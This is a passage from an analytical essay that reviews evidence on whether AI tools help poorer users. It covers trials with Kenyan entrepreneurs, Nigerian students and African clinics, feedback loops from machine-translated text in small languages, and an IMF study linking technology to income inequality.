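If exports to Latin America had risen by 22% and exports elsewhere by 10%, for example, the effect would be 10.9% (1.22 ÷ 1.10 = 1.109). The method assumes that both would have grown equally fast without the new system. The researchers report in a VoxEU column that the two groups had followed parallel trends. The column gives the effect as 17.5%, a figure from an earlier version of the study, so the estimate depends somewhat on how they made it.

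Even the lower figure is large for a modest improvement in translation between two languages that software already handled fairly well. Making an unusable language usable might have a much larger effect, or a smaller one, because eBay's customers already had an internet connection, a way to pay and something they wanted to buy. The study measures American sellers' exports. Latin American buyers found goods they would otherwise have missed, but the extra revenue went to sellers in the richer country.

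### Uneven gains in business and school

Giving small business owners an AI adviser is a more direct test of whether AI can raise poorer people's incomes. Otis, Clarke and colleagues, in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, recruited 640 small business owners in Kenya in 2023. Their average profit was about 20,000 Kenyan shillings (roughly $150) a month. About half got access through WhatsApp to GPT-4, which was instructed to act as a mentor to Kenyan entrepreneurs with limited resources and to offer three to five practical suggestions at a time. The others got links to business training guides.

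On average, the AI adviser made no clear difference to revenue or profit. But when Otis and colleagues split the firms by their earlier performance, the weaker half did nearly 10% worse with it than without it, while the stronger half may have done more than 15% better. The loss is better established than the gain. If the adviser had no effect, chance would produce a gain that large about 7% of the time, and a loss that large less than 1% of the time. If one shop earned 10,000 shillings a month and another earned 30,000, a 10% loss for the first and a 15% gain for the second would raise the ratio of their earnings from 3 to about 3.8.

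Stronger and weaker owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, so the researchers looked at what they did with it. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes stronger owners who picked ideas that suited their business. A cybercafe owner started renting out gaming accessories, and a car-wash owner sold cold drinks to waiting customers. Weaker owners more often followed generic advice to cut prices or advertise. Among weaker firms, about 53% of those with AI mentioned discounts or advertising when they described recent changes, compared with 41% of those without it.

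This pattern doesn't prove that discounts and advertising caused the losses, since 55% of the stronger firms without AI also mentioned them. A discount may help a shop with healthy margins but hurt one that barely covers its costs, or the weaker owners may have set their discounts badly. Differences in how much owners used the adviser or ChatGPT explain the losses less well. The weaker owners sent about as many messages as the stronger ones, and Otis and colleagues found no significant difference in the adviser's effect between frequent ChatGPT users and others.

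Stronger participants also gained more in a trial of after-school English tutoring in Nigeria, but there the weaker ones gained too. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which ran in nine public schools in Benin City in June and July 2024. Of 1,328 student volunteers, 657 were chosen by lottery. Students aged about 15 worked in pairs with Microsoft's Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4, in twelve 90-minute sessions. Teachers supplied an opening prompt that told the chatbot to tutor the students instead of simply giving answers, then walked around to keep the students on task.

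At the end, the chosen students scored 0.24 standard deviations higher in English, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to above about 59% of it. They also did better on the school's regular English exam, by 0.21 standard deviations, although it covered more than the sessions did. Students with better earlier marks and those from better-off homes gained more. De Simone and colleagues suggest that unfamiliarity with computers slowed the poorer students, many of whom had hardly used one before. Girls gained more than boys, though a single girls' school may explain the difference.

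Three features of the trial make the size of the effect uncertain:

- The comparison students had no extra lessons. The trial therefore measures up to 18 hours of supervised practice as well as the chatbot, and a human-led English club might have produced some of the same gain.
- One school had a third of the students. Leaving it out halves the effect on the whole test, which also included questions about AI and computers, from 0.31 to 0.16.
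- Many students missed the final test, 36% of those in the programme and 50% of the others.

De Simone and colleagues report that the effect remains positive and significant after a strict correction for this dropout, which removes the highest scorers from the tutored group until both groups have lost the same share. This is surprising because the correction would remove about the top 22% of the tutored students who took the test. If scores follow a bell curve, that lowers the group's average by about 0.38 standard deviations, more than the effect itself. World Bank analysts later reran the code and reproduced the results, according to De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues' *Reproducibility package for From Chalkboards To Chatbots* (2025). This makes calculation errors less likely, but it can't recover the missing scores.

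The researchers also predict that a full school year would raise scores by 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations, assuming every session adds as much as those in the trial. Six weeks of data is too little to support this. In a review they cite, the median trial in poorer countries' schools raised scores by 0.10 standard deviations. A short programme can still be a good use of money with a much smaller effect than they predict. They also cite a trial in Ghana with an effect about as large as the one they measured, in which students who used an AI maths tutor through a messaging app for an hour a week gained 0.36 standard deviations.

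### Better notes without clearly healthier patients

Patients can benefit from AI they never use if it improves their clinician's decisions. Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult that reads a clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy who came in with a fever and a stuffy nose. A yellow signal about his heart rate prompted the clinician to listen to his chest, and a specialist then confirmed a heart defect.

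Penda and OpenAI studied the tool together before any independent trial. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) found that clinicians who had the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, though Penda had to actively encourage and support them. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then used a randomised trial to test whether patients did better. The trial covered 16 clinics, 103 clinicians and 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and the tool ran on GPT-4o. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as death or symptoms that did not go away.

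Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. These raw rates can mislead because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At the largest clinic, clinicians with the tool saw 1,088 patients and those without it saw 401. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%, but the plausible range is from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public reports this adjusted estimate as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, though there were slightly more failures with the tool (102) than without it (94).

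The trial makes a large effect unlikely, but it was too small to detect a modest one. One of the researchers told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people, 14 times as many as took part. If the model does prevent about five failures per 1,000 patients, as estimated, that would matter a great deal in a national health system, because the model costs only four cents per patient. Spending on antibiotics also fell by about 15 cents per patient, although the researchers did not decide to examine spending until after the trial.

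Independent experts read 2,000 of the records and more often rated diagnoses and treatment plans as appropriate when the clinician had the tool. But the trial found no significant difference in specific decisions, such as whether patients with a fever got the right antibiotic treatment.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a study in Kano, northern Nigeria, suggests one reason for this mismatch. In the study, 21 community health workers wrote a care plan for each patient, then revised it after reading feedback from a language model. A doctor at the clinic examined the same patient, then judged both plans without knowing which was which. Academic doctors who saw only the written notes preferred the plans revised with AI, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement.

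Laboratory tests supported the doctors on site. With AI, the health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative, but more urinary infection and anaemia tests that came back negative, and they did not detect significantly more cases of any of the three. A language model can make a note more complete without making up for what the health worker missed during the consultation. Giving the model the symptoms the doctor had recorded improved its feedback, but closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctors'.

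Doctors treated all the patients in Kano, so the study couldn't measure whether AI would have changed anyone's health. It also covered only two private clinics. Even so, Abaluck and colleagues conclude that this kind of support is not yet a public health priority in poorer countries. The Penda results don't contradict that conclusion, because they too are clearest for the quality of the notes.

### When weaker users gain more

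The best-known evidence that AI can narrow gaps in performance comes from customer-support workers. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered questions from a software company's customers. The company gradually introduced an AI assistant that followed each chat and suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in speed and quality, while the most experienced became slightly faster but did slightly lower-quality work. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't.

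The assistant had learned from past chats, including those of the company's best agents, so it could hand a beginner the reply that an expert would have written. For a tool like this, which supplies missing skill, the benefit of copying an answer is simple to write down:

gain = quality of the tool's answer − quality of the user's own answer

If the tool's answer scores 70 out of 100, a beginner whose own answer would score 50 gains 20 points by copying it. An expert whose own answer would score 80 loses 10 points by copying the tool's answer, and so should ignore it.

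The Kenyan adviser worked differently. It offered several suggestions, some helpful and some harmful for a particular business, and left the owner to choose. The average result of acting on one is then:

average result = p × G − (1 − p) × L

Here p is the share of the chosen suggestions that help, G is the gain from a helpful suggestion and L is the loss from a harmful one. Suppose a helpful suggestion raises profit by 10% and a harmful one lowers it by 10%. Given the same advice, an owner who picks helpful suggestions 80% of the time gains an average of 6% per suggestion, while one who picks them 30% of the time loses an average of 4%.

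This also fits the results from Kano. The model's recommendations were about as likely to move a health worker's tests and prescriptions closer to the doctor's as further away. The health workers followed about a third of the recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that moved them closer. With p near one half, gains and losses should roughly cancel, and the doctors on site saw almost no change.

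Users need less judgment if most of the advice is good. At Penda, experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and rated 92% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed 20%, partly followed 57% and ignored the rest, and the experts considered 72% of these choices unjustified. Unlike weaker shopkeepers, who need more help to question the tool's advice, weaker clinicians at Penda may therefore need more encouragement to trust it.

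Better models should make p larger, which would help weaker users most. The business and school trials used GPT-4 and the Penda trial used GPT-4o, both now far behind the best models. But a better model cannot fully compensate for missing information. The Kenyan adviser had only the information an owner typed in, and the researchers suggest giving such tools access to a business's accounts so that the tools themselves can filter out unsuitable ideas.

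The way people use a tool can also cancel out its benefits. De Simone and colleagues cite a trial in Türkiye in which access to a language model improved students' maths results but could harm their long-term learning if they used it as a crutch. A copied answer can solve a customer's problem whether or not the support agent understands it, but a student who copies an answer learns nothing. The first formula therefore applies to the student's homework but not to her education.

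Weaker users are not always poorer, however. The study of support agents shows that workers in a poorer country can gain from an American company's software, which can even improve their English. But the study measured output, and higher output benefits the employer but may not raise the workers' pay. In the Kenyan trial, which comes closer to measuring income, the firms that started with less ended up further behind.

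### Who took part, and in which language

The people in these trials were better educated, better connected or better supported than the poorest people in their countries. The table compares them.

| Study | Who took part | Language | Support around the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | eBay's sellers and buyers | English and Spanish | none beyond the website |
| Otis and colleagues | business owners who answered online advertisements | mainly English | introduction to AI and a specially written prompt |
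| De Simone and colleagues | volunteers from schools with computer labs | English | trained teachers, lesson guides and monitors |
| Agweyu and colleagues | clinicians and patients in urban private clinics | written clinical notes | software built into patient records, regular audits |
| Abaluck and colleagues | health workers and patients in two private clinics | written clinical notes | training, research staff and a doctor for every patient |
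| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | employees of a customer-support operation | English | an assistant built for the job |

The "weaker" business owners in Kenya were weak only relative to the others in the trial. Of the participants, 53% had finished college and 10% had never started it. Accounts of their experience with AI conflict. According to the trial's appendix, 36% used ChatGPT at least once a week, but the researchers write in their article that 80% had never used any such tool. Anyone who could not read or had no smartphone could not have taken part.

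English was a natural choice for these trials because it was the subject of the Nigerian lessons and is the usual language of medical records in Kenya and Nigeria. Daepp and Slaughter also found that many Africans who already use chatbots write to them in English. In the clinics, health workers listened to patients and wrote up the conversations as notes before the model received any input. Models are weakest at this part of the job in languages such as Hausa.

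The 2021 argument, by contrast, is about people whom a model serves badly because of how they speak or write. None of the five language-model trials in the table tested a tool on such people. If an English-speaking shopkeeper with a college degree can lose money by following the wrong suggestion, a shopkeeper who gets a garbled version of it in her own language seems at least as likely to lose money. She might also ignore the adviser, and so avoid the loss but miss any gain.

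*Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026), a study from Rwanda, reports that all the models tested gave better answers than local clinicians. Gemini-2, for example, beat general practitioners by an average of 0.83 points out of 5. The models did slightly worse in Kinyarwanda than in English but still beat the clinicians, at less than a five-hundredth of the cost per answer. But the study scored only answers, and the research in Kano shows how heavily care depends on what a health worker notices in the patient.

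The other study, *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (2026), is a randomised trial with 2,113 people in cities and villages across 11 Chinese provinces. People who prepared for a medical consultation with a chatbot and online lessons scored 2.95 on a test of health awareness, compared with 2.34 for those who had only the consultation. The result is encouraging for rural users, but models handle Chinese well, and the trial tested participants' knowledge rather than measuring their health.

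### Trials in local languages

Trials now under way involve people more like those in the 2021 argument. The largest trials test Digital Green's FarmerChat. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate, 2025) is a registered trial in 600 villages in Nakuru County, Kenya, that runs until March 2027. Researchers will install the app on farmers' phones in half the villages, then compare knowledge, farming practices, harvests and income between the two groups.

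A second FarmerChat trial takes place in Oromia, Ethiopia. Most people there speak Oromo, which most language models did not support when Digital Green was building its service in the region. AEA RCT Registry's *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (2026) describes a plan to follow more than 2,600 farming households in 317 villages until January 2028. In a third of the villages, government farm advisers learn to use the app. In another third, the advisers also encourage farmers to use it themselves. The remaining villages are the comparison group. The trial could show whether farmers gain more by using the app directly or through an adviser who knows their fields.

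The Ethiopian trial may miss a useful but moderate effect. The researchers calculate that they can reliably detect an increase in farm revenue only if it is about 21% or more. An 11% increase, the size of the effect on eBay exports, would be valuable to a poor household, but the trial could easily miss it. Differences in what farmers know, or in whether they plant in rows, should be easier to detect than differences in income.

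Other trials have narrower aims. The AEA RCT Registry's *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty* describes a trial of an AI adviser that works in the local language in 240 maize-growing villages in northern Nigeria. All the farmers can use it, so the trial compares versions of the service and can't show whether farmers are better off with it than without it. In Kenya, J-PAL's *LLM-Powered Digital Advisory Services for Agripreneurs and Smallholders* describes a pilot that runs until January 2027 and combines advice with help coordinating farmers and the local entrepreneurs who serve them.

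A trial that began in Nigeria in 2025 focuses on rural health workers with poor connections. PATH's *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline* (2025) describes a free phone line that answers their questions about diagnosis and treatment, so they don't need a computer. The phone line removes an obstacle that the Penda trial avoided by working in clinics with electronic records.

The Oromia trial compares farmers who have FarmerChat with farmers who don't, so even a clear success would not show how much farmers gain from better language quality. Only the eBay study changed language quality while keeping the rest of the service the same. A developer with a better Oromo speech recogniser could do the same by giving it to a random half of its users first, then comparing their harvests with those of farmers still using the old one.

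## Users who leave and text that degrades: the feedback loop

A farmer in Oromia who gets useless answers from an app may stop using it. The developer then has fewer Oromo recordings for improving the next version. Poor service can also do lasting damage if people publish bad machine translations, because the next model may learn from them. These two loops need separate evidence because the first starts when people abandon a bad product and the second when they keep using one.

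### When badly served users leave

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled a service that retrains on data from its current users. The number of users in group k changes like this:

λₖ(t+1) = λₖ(t) × ν(Rₖ) + bₖ

Here λₖ(t) is the group's number of users in period t, Rₖ is its average error, ν(Rₖ) is the share of users who stay at that level of error, and bₖ is the number of new arrivals. After each period, the maker trains the next model to minimise the average error over everyone who remains. A group with 8% of the users therefore has about 8% of the weight in that average.

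Suppose a service has one group of 80 users and another of 20. Each period, it keeps 90% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller one, while 8 new users join the larger group and 2 join the smaller one. The larger group stays at 80 (80 × 0.9 + 8). The smaller group falls to 16 after one period and about 9 after five, then settles at about 6.7, which is the number who join each period divided by the share who leave (2 ÷ 0.3). Its share of all users falls from 20% to 7.7%.

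In the example so far, the model has not got worse. But the smaller group's reduced influence could make the retrained model less accurate for that group. If its retention then drops to 60%, the group settles at 5 users, or 5.9%. New arrivals keep it from disappearing. Even if every member left after one period, the group would still have 2 users at any time, unless the product's bad reputation also put off newcomers.

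Groups that start out equal can become unequal too. Hashimoto and colleagues give the example of a model that can return only one number, when half its users want −1 and half want 1. The best compromise is 0. If the users who want 1 happen to reach 51%, the best compromise moves to 0.02, the other group's error rises, and more of that group leave. If users are sensitive enough to errors, the imbalance grows until the model serves only one group.

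This happens because the model can't improve for one group without getting worse for the other. A chatbot can answer a question in Hausa differently from one in English, so the conflict is much weaker. Some conflict remains because languages in one model share its limited capacity.

To find out how users react to errors, Hashimoto and colleagues built ten simple autocomplete programs from 366,361 tweets, varying the share in African American English from 10% to 90%. A thousand online workers each retyped ten tweets, either all in African American English or all in Standard American English, with help from one of the programs. They then reported how satisfied they were and whether they would use it for their own writing. Because running a live service would have cost too much, the researchers put the answers into their equation and simulated what would happen over time.

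The experiment measured intentions, and nobody left a service. The workers also typed in a dialect the researchers assigned, which may not have been their own. Real users may put up with errors if they have no alternative, or leave for reasons other than accuracy. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019), a later theoretical paper, gives the example of loan applicants who stay if they are approved.

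### Training for the worst-served users

Hashimoto and colleagues' remedy is to train the model on its largest errors. Instead of minimising the average error, the maker picks a threshold η and minimises the average of this quantity:

max(error − η, 0)²

With a threshold of 1, errors of 0.5, 2 and 4 count as 0, 1 and 9. This method therefore gives the largest error nine times the weight of the middle one, compared with twice the weight in ordinary training. The developer doesn't need to know which group each user belongs to, which is useful because few services record their users' dialect.

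For tweets in African American English, the remedy raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share of people who would keep using the program from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for tweets in Standard American English.

Even a slight drop in the larger group's retention can cancel out the users gained in the smaller group. In the earlier example, raising the smaller group's retention from 70% to 85% would double its long-run size, from 6.7 to 13.3. But if the larger group's retention slipped from 90% to 89%, that group would shrink from 80 to 72.7, and the service would have slightly fewer users in total. A firm that cares only about the total would have no reason to adopt the remedy, and if the smaller group were poorer, the firm would lose revenue too.

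The method also handles noisy data poorly. It gives extra weight to text on which the model makes large errors, which may be text in a neglected dialect or a garbled sentence. This is a serious drawback for languages in which much of the available text is garbled.

The feedback-loop model fits some products better than others. Speech recognisers and keyboards can learn from their users, and Jacaranda Health trained its model on messages mothers had sent to its service. General language models learn mostly from other text. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that only text collected from the web is plentiful enough to train them. When a Hausa speaker gives up on a chatbot, the next general model loses very little training text. For these models, the loop would have to work mainly through what people publish.

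### What people and machines publish

*Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* describes how people might write less in a language that AI handles badly. The broadest figures don't show a shift to English. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.1 million web pages collected between 2019 and August 2026. Over that period, the estimated share of pages entirely in English fell from 39.0% to 35.9%, while the share with no English rose from 35.8% to 37.3%. These figures group Spanish and Japanese with Hausa and Oromo, so they could hide a decline in small languages.

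Web translations provide more evidence that machines add bad text. Thompson and colleagues assembled 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages from web pages collected between 2017 and 2020, and grouped those that were translations of each other. Translated sentences in the ten languages with the most text appeared in an average of 4.0 languages, compared with 8.6 for those in the ten languages with the least. Few people would pay human translators to put the same sentence into eight languages, so this pattern suggests machine translation.

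Sentences that appeared in many languages were also worse translations. On an automatic quality measure, sentences in eight or more languages scored 68.3, while those in only two scored 74.5. Much of the content was poor even before translation. Most of the widely translated English sentences that the researchers sampled came from articles that took little expertise to write, such as six tips for new boat owners. The researchers suspect that the publishers wanted advertising revenue.

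Thompson and colleagues conclude that machines produced a large fraction of all web text in lower-resource languages. This is partly an inference, because they could calculate the translated share of all text only for the 54 largest languages. They also measured translation quality only between English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese, so the quality of the Yoruba or Swahili text is unknown. Languages that no translation program supports should have escaped the problem, and the languages most at risk are those that software translates poorly.

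Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI text will do the most damage in small languages. They are concerned about model collapse, the loss of quality and variety that can occur when models learn from earlier models' output. Rare words and expressions disappear first. A small language also has less human writing to dilute the AI text. If AI adds 10,000 pages to a language with 100,000 human-written pages, it accounts for 9% of the total, compared with 67% in a language with only 5,000 human-written pages.

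The evidence for this is still thin. Jarvis and colleagues ran a small test with GPT-2, a model from 2019, in which adding generated text most affected Swedish and Polish, neither of which is a low-resource language. They also acknowledge research in which models stabilised after several generations when enough human text remained in the training data. The most severe collapses occurred in experiments that replaced all the human text, which no developer would do in practice.

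So far, AI text has spread faster in English. Visokay and colleagues estimate that in August 2026 it appeared on 32.8% of English-only pages and 17.0% of pages without English. The gap hardly changed when they compared similar kinds of sites and pages of similar length. This is evidence against AI text taking over other languages first, but only for those languages as a whole. If AI had written every page in a language that makes up 0.1% of non-English pages, the average would barely change. The estimate also leaves out most of the older machine translations that Thompson and colleagues found, because it counts only text that language models wrote or edited.

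### Small Wikipedias

Language-model developers often treat Wikipedia as a source of good text, and in some languages it is one of very few public sources. In *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024) ran every non-English edition through filters that developers normally use on messy web pages. The filters removed 29% of the articles but only 12% of the text, because most of the removed articles were short.

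Removing exact duplicates alone cut almost 60% of the Yoruba edition's 33,819 articles. Many of the duplicates contained only the word "Reference". In Dagbani, a language of Ghana, 48 articles about different places had identical text. Bots and templates produced much of this material, often before modern chatbots existed. Large editions had the problem too, and the filters removed nearly half the articles in Swedish.

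Size and wealth don't determine quality. Of the languages with the least data, 113 had editions in the best of four quality tiers, probably because dedicated volunteers look after them. Tatariya and colleagues also trained models on the filtered text. These generally did as well as or better than models trained on the original text, and the gains were largest for the lower-quality editions. This is direct evidence that bad text can make a model worse and that the model's maker can undo some of the damage with little effort.

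Filters for duplicate text won't catch a fluent but wrong translation. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) traced how 889 Wikipedia articles in various languages were created. Bots or Wikipedia's translation tool played a large part in 44 of 106 Swahili articles (41.5%), compared with 15% in Hindi and at most 7% in most European languages. The study did not assess the quality of the translations.

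In September 2025, Wikipedia's parent organisation decided to close the Greenlandic edition. *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* gives the reasons: most articles were short or unintelligible, and translation software had frequently produced nonsense that could misrepresent the language. Eurac Research's *Greenland* cites a 2025 MIT report that attributes much of the text to people who didn't speak Greenlandic. Only one or two Greenlanders had contributed in two decades, so almost nobody could correct the mistakes. Any model trained on an old copy of the site could still learn from those mistakes.

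AI translation can also enlarge a small Wikipedia without ruining it. The National Library of Wales used AI to produce 1,000 Welsh texts, according to its report *Developing responsible approaches to AI generated content in the Welsh language*. Almost all needed small corrections, but producing and checking them took a fraction of the time needed to write them from scratch. The Welsh editing community agreed to the project before the main batch went online. Paid translators working with less supervision did worse. According to 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles*, their articles had swapped sources or unsupported sentences, and editors restricted several of the translators. The outcome seems to depend heavily on whether someone who knows the language checks the text.

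### Filtering out machine translations

A maker could try to remove machine translations before training, but current models are bad at recognising them. In *Human vs Machine Translation Detection*, Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen (2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 whether a person or a machine had translated each sentence. On one set of Swahili sentences, GPT-5 correctly identified 75% of the human translations but only 14% of the machine ones.

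Suppose a developer used GPT-5 to filter 1,000 human and 1,000 machine translations of this kind. It would remove 250 of the human translations but only 140 of the machine ones, so the remaining text would contain a higher proportion of machine translation. The best result in Swahili, from Gemini on a different set, was still poor. A filter based on it would remove 460 of 1,000 machine translations and 230 of 1,000 human ones.

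Smaller models trained specifically to detect machine translation did well on the kinds of text and translation programs in their training data. They caught far fewer translations from unfamiliar programs, although longer passages helped. Bad translations were easier to detect than good ones, so the most harmful text may also be the easiest to remove.

Simpler methods can work too. Thompson and colleagues suggest removing sentences that appear in many languages. They also report that another team that collects translated text could filter out most of its material in low-resource languages by looking for traces of common translation plug-ins. Such a filter improves quality but may leave a model's developer with very little text.

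Machine translation can also affect the tests developers use to measure progress. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) replaced the human translations in a set of test sentences with translations by GPT-4o-mini. In most cases, translation programs then scored higher, and their ranking could change. If AI text gets into the tests for a small language, a program could appear to improve because its output is closer to that of other machines, even if the language's speakers find it no more useful.

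### What weakens the loop

Longpre and colleagues found that models carry over some of what they learn from English and from related languages, so a general model can get better at a language without any new text in that language. Jarvis and colleagues warn that further training on a narrow task can erase some of this learning.

Makers can buy text or generate it. *SMOL* (2025) provides professional translations for 115 languages, and foundations and non-profits have paid for recordings in others. *CUTE* (2025) used machine translation to create a large body of training text in Uyghur and Tibetan. Machine translation also fills websites with bad sentences, but here the makers knew which text came from a machine and asked native speakers to score the translations. *SMOL* acknowledges that better tools can also add to the problem, because people may use them to publish more AI text in the same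 languages.

Competition can bring in firms that know a language well. Greenlandic has only about 60,000 speakers, but a local publisher built its own translator and offers it to subscribers. *How a Greenlandic publisher uses its own AI translator to boost subscriptions* reports that some people may subscribe mainly for the translator. Large companies also have a reason to enter new markets once they have won most of the English-language customers they can. But they may still build more for people who spend more, as grocery manufacturers do.

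Progress in Yoruba suggests that these forces can be stronger than the loop. The Yoruba Wikipedia is among the poorer editions, and Thompson and colleagues' findings suggest that much of the other Yoruba text online may be machine translation. Yet between 2025 and 2026, Anthropic's large model closed most of the gap between its Yoruba and English exam scores. If bad text were keeping service poor for Yoruba speakers, this gap should have stayed wide. However, those scores don't measure how well the model writes Yoruba. Dagbani also has far fewer speakers than Yoruba, which has tens of millions, so it might not benefit from the same forces.

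### What evidence would show a closed loop

A loop can make a gap larger without making it grow forever. Suppose that each point of accuracy a group loses leads to a further loss of g points in the next version of the model. If g is less than 1, the losses shrink each time, and their total is:

total loss = first loss ÷ (1 − g)

With g at 0.4, an initial loss of 10 points grows to about 16.7 and stops there. With g at 1 or more, the losses never die out. The value of g is roughly the product of how many users an error drives away, how much useful data leaves with them, and how much losing that data harms the next model. One weak step is therefore enough to make the loop fade.

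To measure g, researchers would have to follow the same group through at least two versions of a product. A company that makes a speech recogniser could give an improved version to a random half of the speakers of a badly served language and count how many people in each half keep using the product. It could then train a new recogniser on each half's recordings and test both on the same speech. If the recogniser trained on recordings from the half with the improved version made fewer errors, and its users then stayed longer, the company would have observed the full loop. For text, researchers could train identical models on a small Wikipedia as it was before and after an influx of AI translations. They would also need to find out whether people who use the worse model publish more bad text or write less themselves.

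No study appears to have followed one group through all these steps. Hashimoto and colleagues measured whether people would keep using a program and simulated the rest. Tatariya and colleagues measured how bad text affects a model, but not how that model affects what people write next. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* compared countries and found no significant change in the usage gap between 2024 and 2025, but a slow feedback loop could easily go undetected in two years of data.

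## The IMF study: technological progress and income inequality

The last step of the 2021 argument links AI products to incomes. Weidinger and colleagues cite *Rising Income Inequality* (Jaumotte, Lall and Papageorgiou, 2013) as evidence that technological progress is the biggest driver of "increasing global income inequality". This IMF study found that inequality within countries rose as computers spread. It did not measure global inequality, which is inequality among everyone in the world and so also depends on gaps between countries.

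### What the study measured

Jaumotte and colleagues used household surveys from 51 countries, 20 of them developed and 31 developing, between 1981 and 2003. Each survey gave them a Gini coefficient, which for incomes runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has it all. They then looked for factors that changed along with it. In simplified form, their equation is:

ln(Gini) = a × technology + b × globalisation + c × other factors + country effect + year effect

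The study measures technology as the share of computing and communications equipment in a country's total capital, which also includes other machinery and buildings. Globalisation covers exports, tariffs and foreign investment. The other factors include schooling, bank credit and the shares of workers in farming and industry.

The country effect is a constant for each country that accounts for everything about it that stays the same. It lets the researchers study how inequality in Brazil changed without explaining why Brazil is more unequal than France. This was a sensible choice, because some surveys record income and others record spending, so their levels are hard to compare. But it means that the gap between average incomes in Brazil and France does not affect the results.

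On average, the Gini rose by 0.42% a year. That is a percentage of the Gini itself, so a country that started at 0.40 would have reached about 0.44 after 22 years. The researchers attribute a rise of 0.74% a year to technology and 0.08% to globalisation. Other changes, including better access to education and a shift of workers out of farming, offset almost half of this combined rise. In developing countries, technology added 0.83% a year and globalisation almost nothing.

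Globalisation's overall link to inequality is small partly because its components cancel out. More exports and lower tariffs go with less inequality, while a one-standard-deviation rise in foreign direct investment, such as a company building a factory abroad, goes with a 2.9% higher Gini. A one-standard-deviation rise in the technology share also goes with a 2.9% higher Gini, so technology's link to inequality is stronger than that of globalisation as a whole, but not stronger than that of foreign investment alone.

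The evidence for technology's effect is also fairly weak. The average country had only about five surveys in 22 years. In the main version of the equation, the technology coefficient is significant only at the 10% level, so if technology had no effect, chance would still produce a coefficient that large between 5% and 10% of the time. Trade may also lead firms to buy computers, in which case part of the effect attributed to technology is due to trade. The researchers tried to correct for the possibility that inequality affects trade and foreign investment, but they made no such correction for computers.

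In the study's favour, the technology coefficient barely changes when the researchers leave out globalisation, and it is larger when they compare only the first and last survey from each country. They call their results suggestive rather than definitive, but the 2021 report's one-line summary omits this caution.

### Higher pay for skill

Inequality rose in these countries even though the real incomes of the poorest fifth increased in nearly all regions. The poorest fifth's share of national income changed little, and the richest fifth gained mostly at the expense of people in the middle.

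Jaumotte and colleagues attribute this to the demand for skilled workers. A firm that buys computers needs more people who can work with them and fewer who do routine tasks, so skilled workers' pay rises faster. Owners of capital may also gain. More years of schooling are associated with lower inequality, presumably because more people can then take the better-paid jobs, although the researchers could not estimate this effect precisely.

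The 2021 argument is that poorer people benefit less because the products work badly for them. The process in the IMF study is different, since an accounting program that works equally well in every language can still replace a clerk and raise an accountant's pay. Making models equally accurate for everyone would therefore not stop it. That process may not apply to AI, since the least skilled customer-support agents gained most from an AI assistant, though the weaker shopkeepers in Kenya lost money with one.

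### How inequality can rise in every country and fall in the world

Suppose the world has two countries with two people each. In the poor country, both people earn 1, and in the rich country both earn 10. Later, the poor country's incomes are 2 and 4 and the rich country's are 9 and 13. For a group of n people, the Gini is:

Gini = sum of |difference| over all ordered pairs of people ÷ (2 × n² × average income)

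Each pair counts twice, once in each order. At the start, the differences among the four people add up to 72 and the average income is 5.5, so the Gini is 72 ÷ (2 × 16 × 5.5), or 0.41. Later, the differences add up to 76 and the average is 7, so the Gini falls to 76 ÷ (2 × 16 × 7), or 0.34.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Incomes in the poor country | 1 and 1 | 2 and 4 |
| Incomes in the rich country | 10 and 10 | 9 and 13 |
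| Gini in the poor country | 0 | 0.17 |
| Gini in the rich country | 0 | 0.09 |
| Gini of all four people | 0.41 | 0.34 |

Inequality rises within both countries, but global inequality falls because the rich country's average income drops from 10 times the poor country's to less than 4 times. A study like that of Jaumotte and colleagues would record only the two increases. The misunderstanding may have begun with their statement that technology had a larger effect than globalisation "at a global level", by which they mean on average across the countries in their sample.

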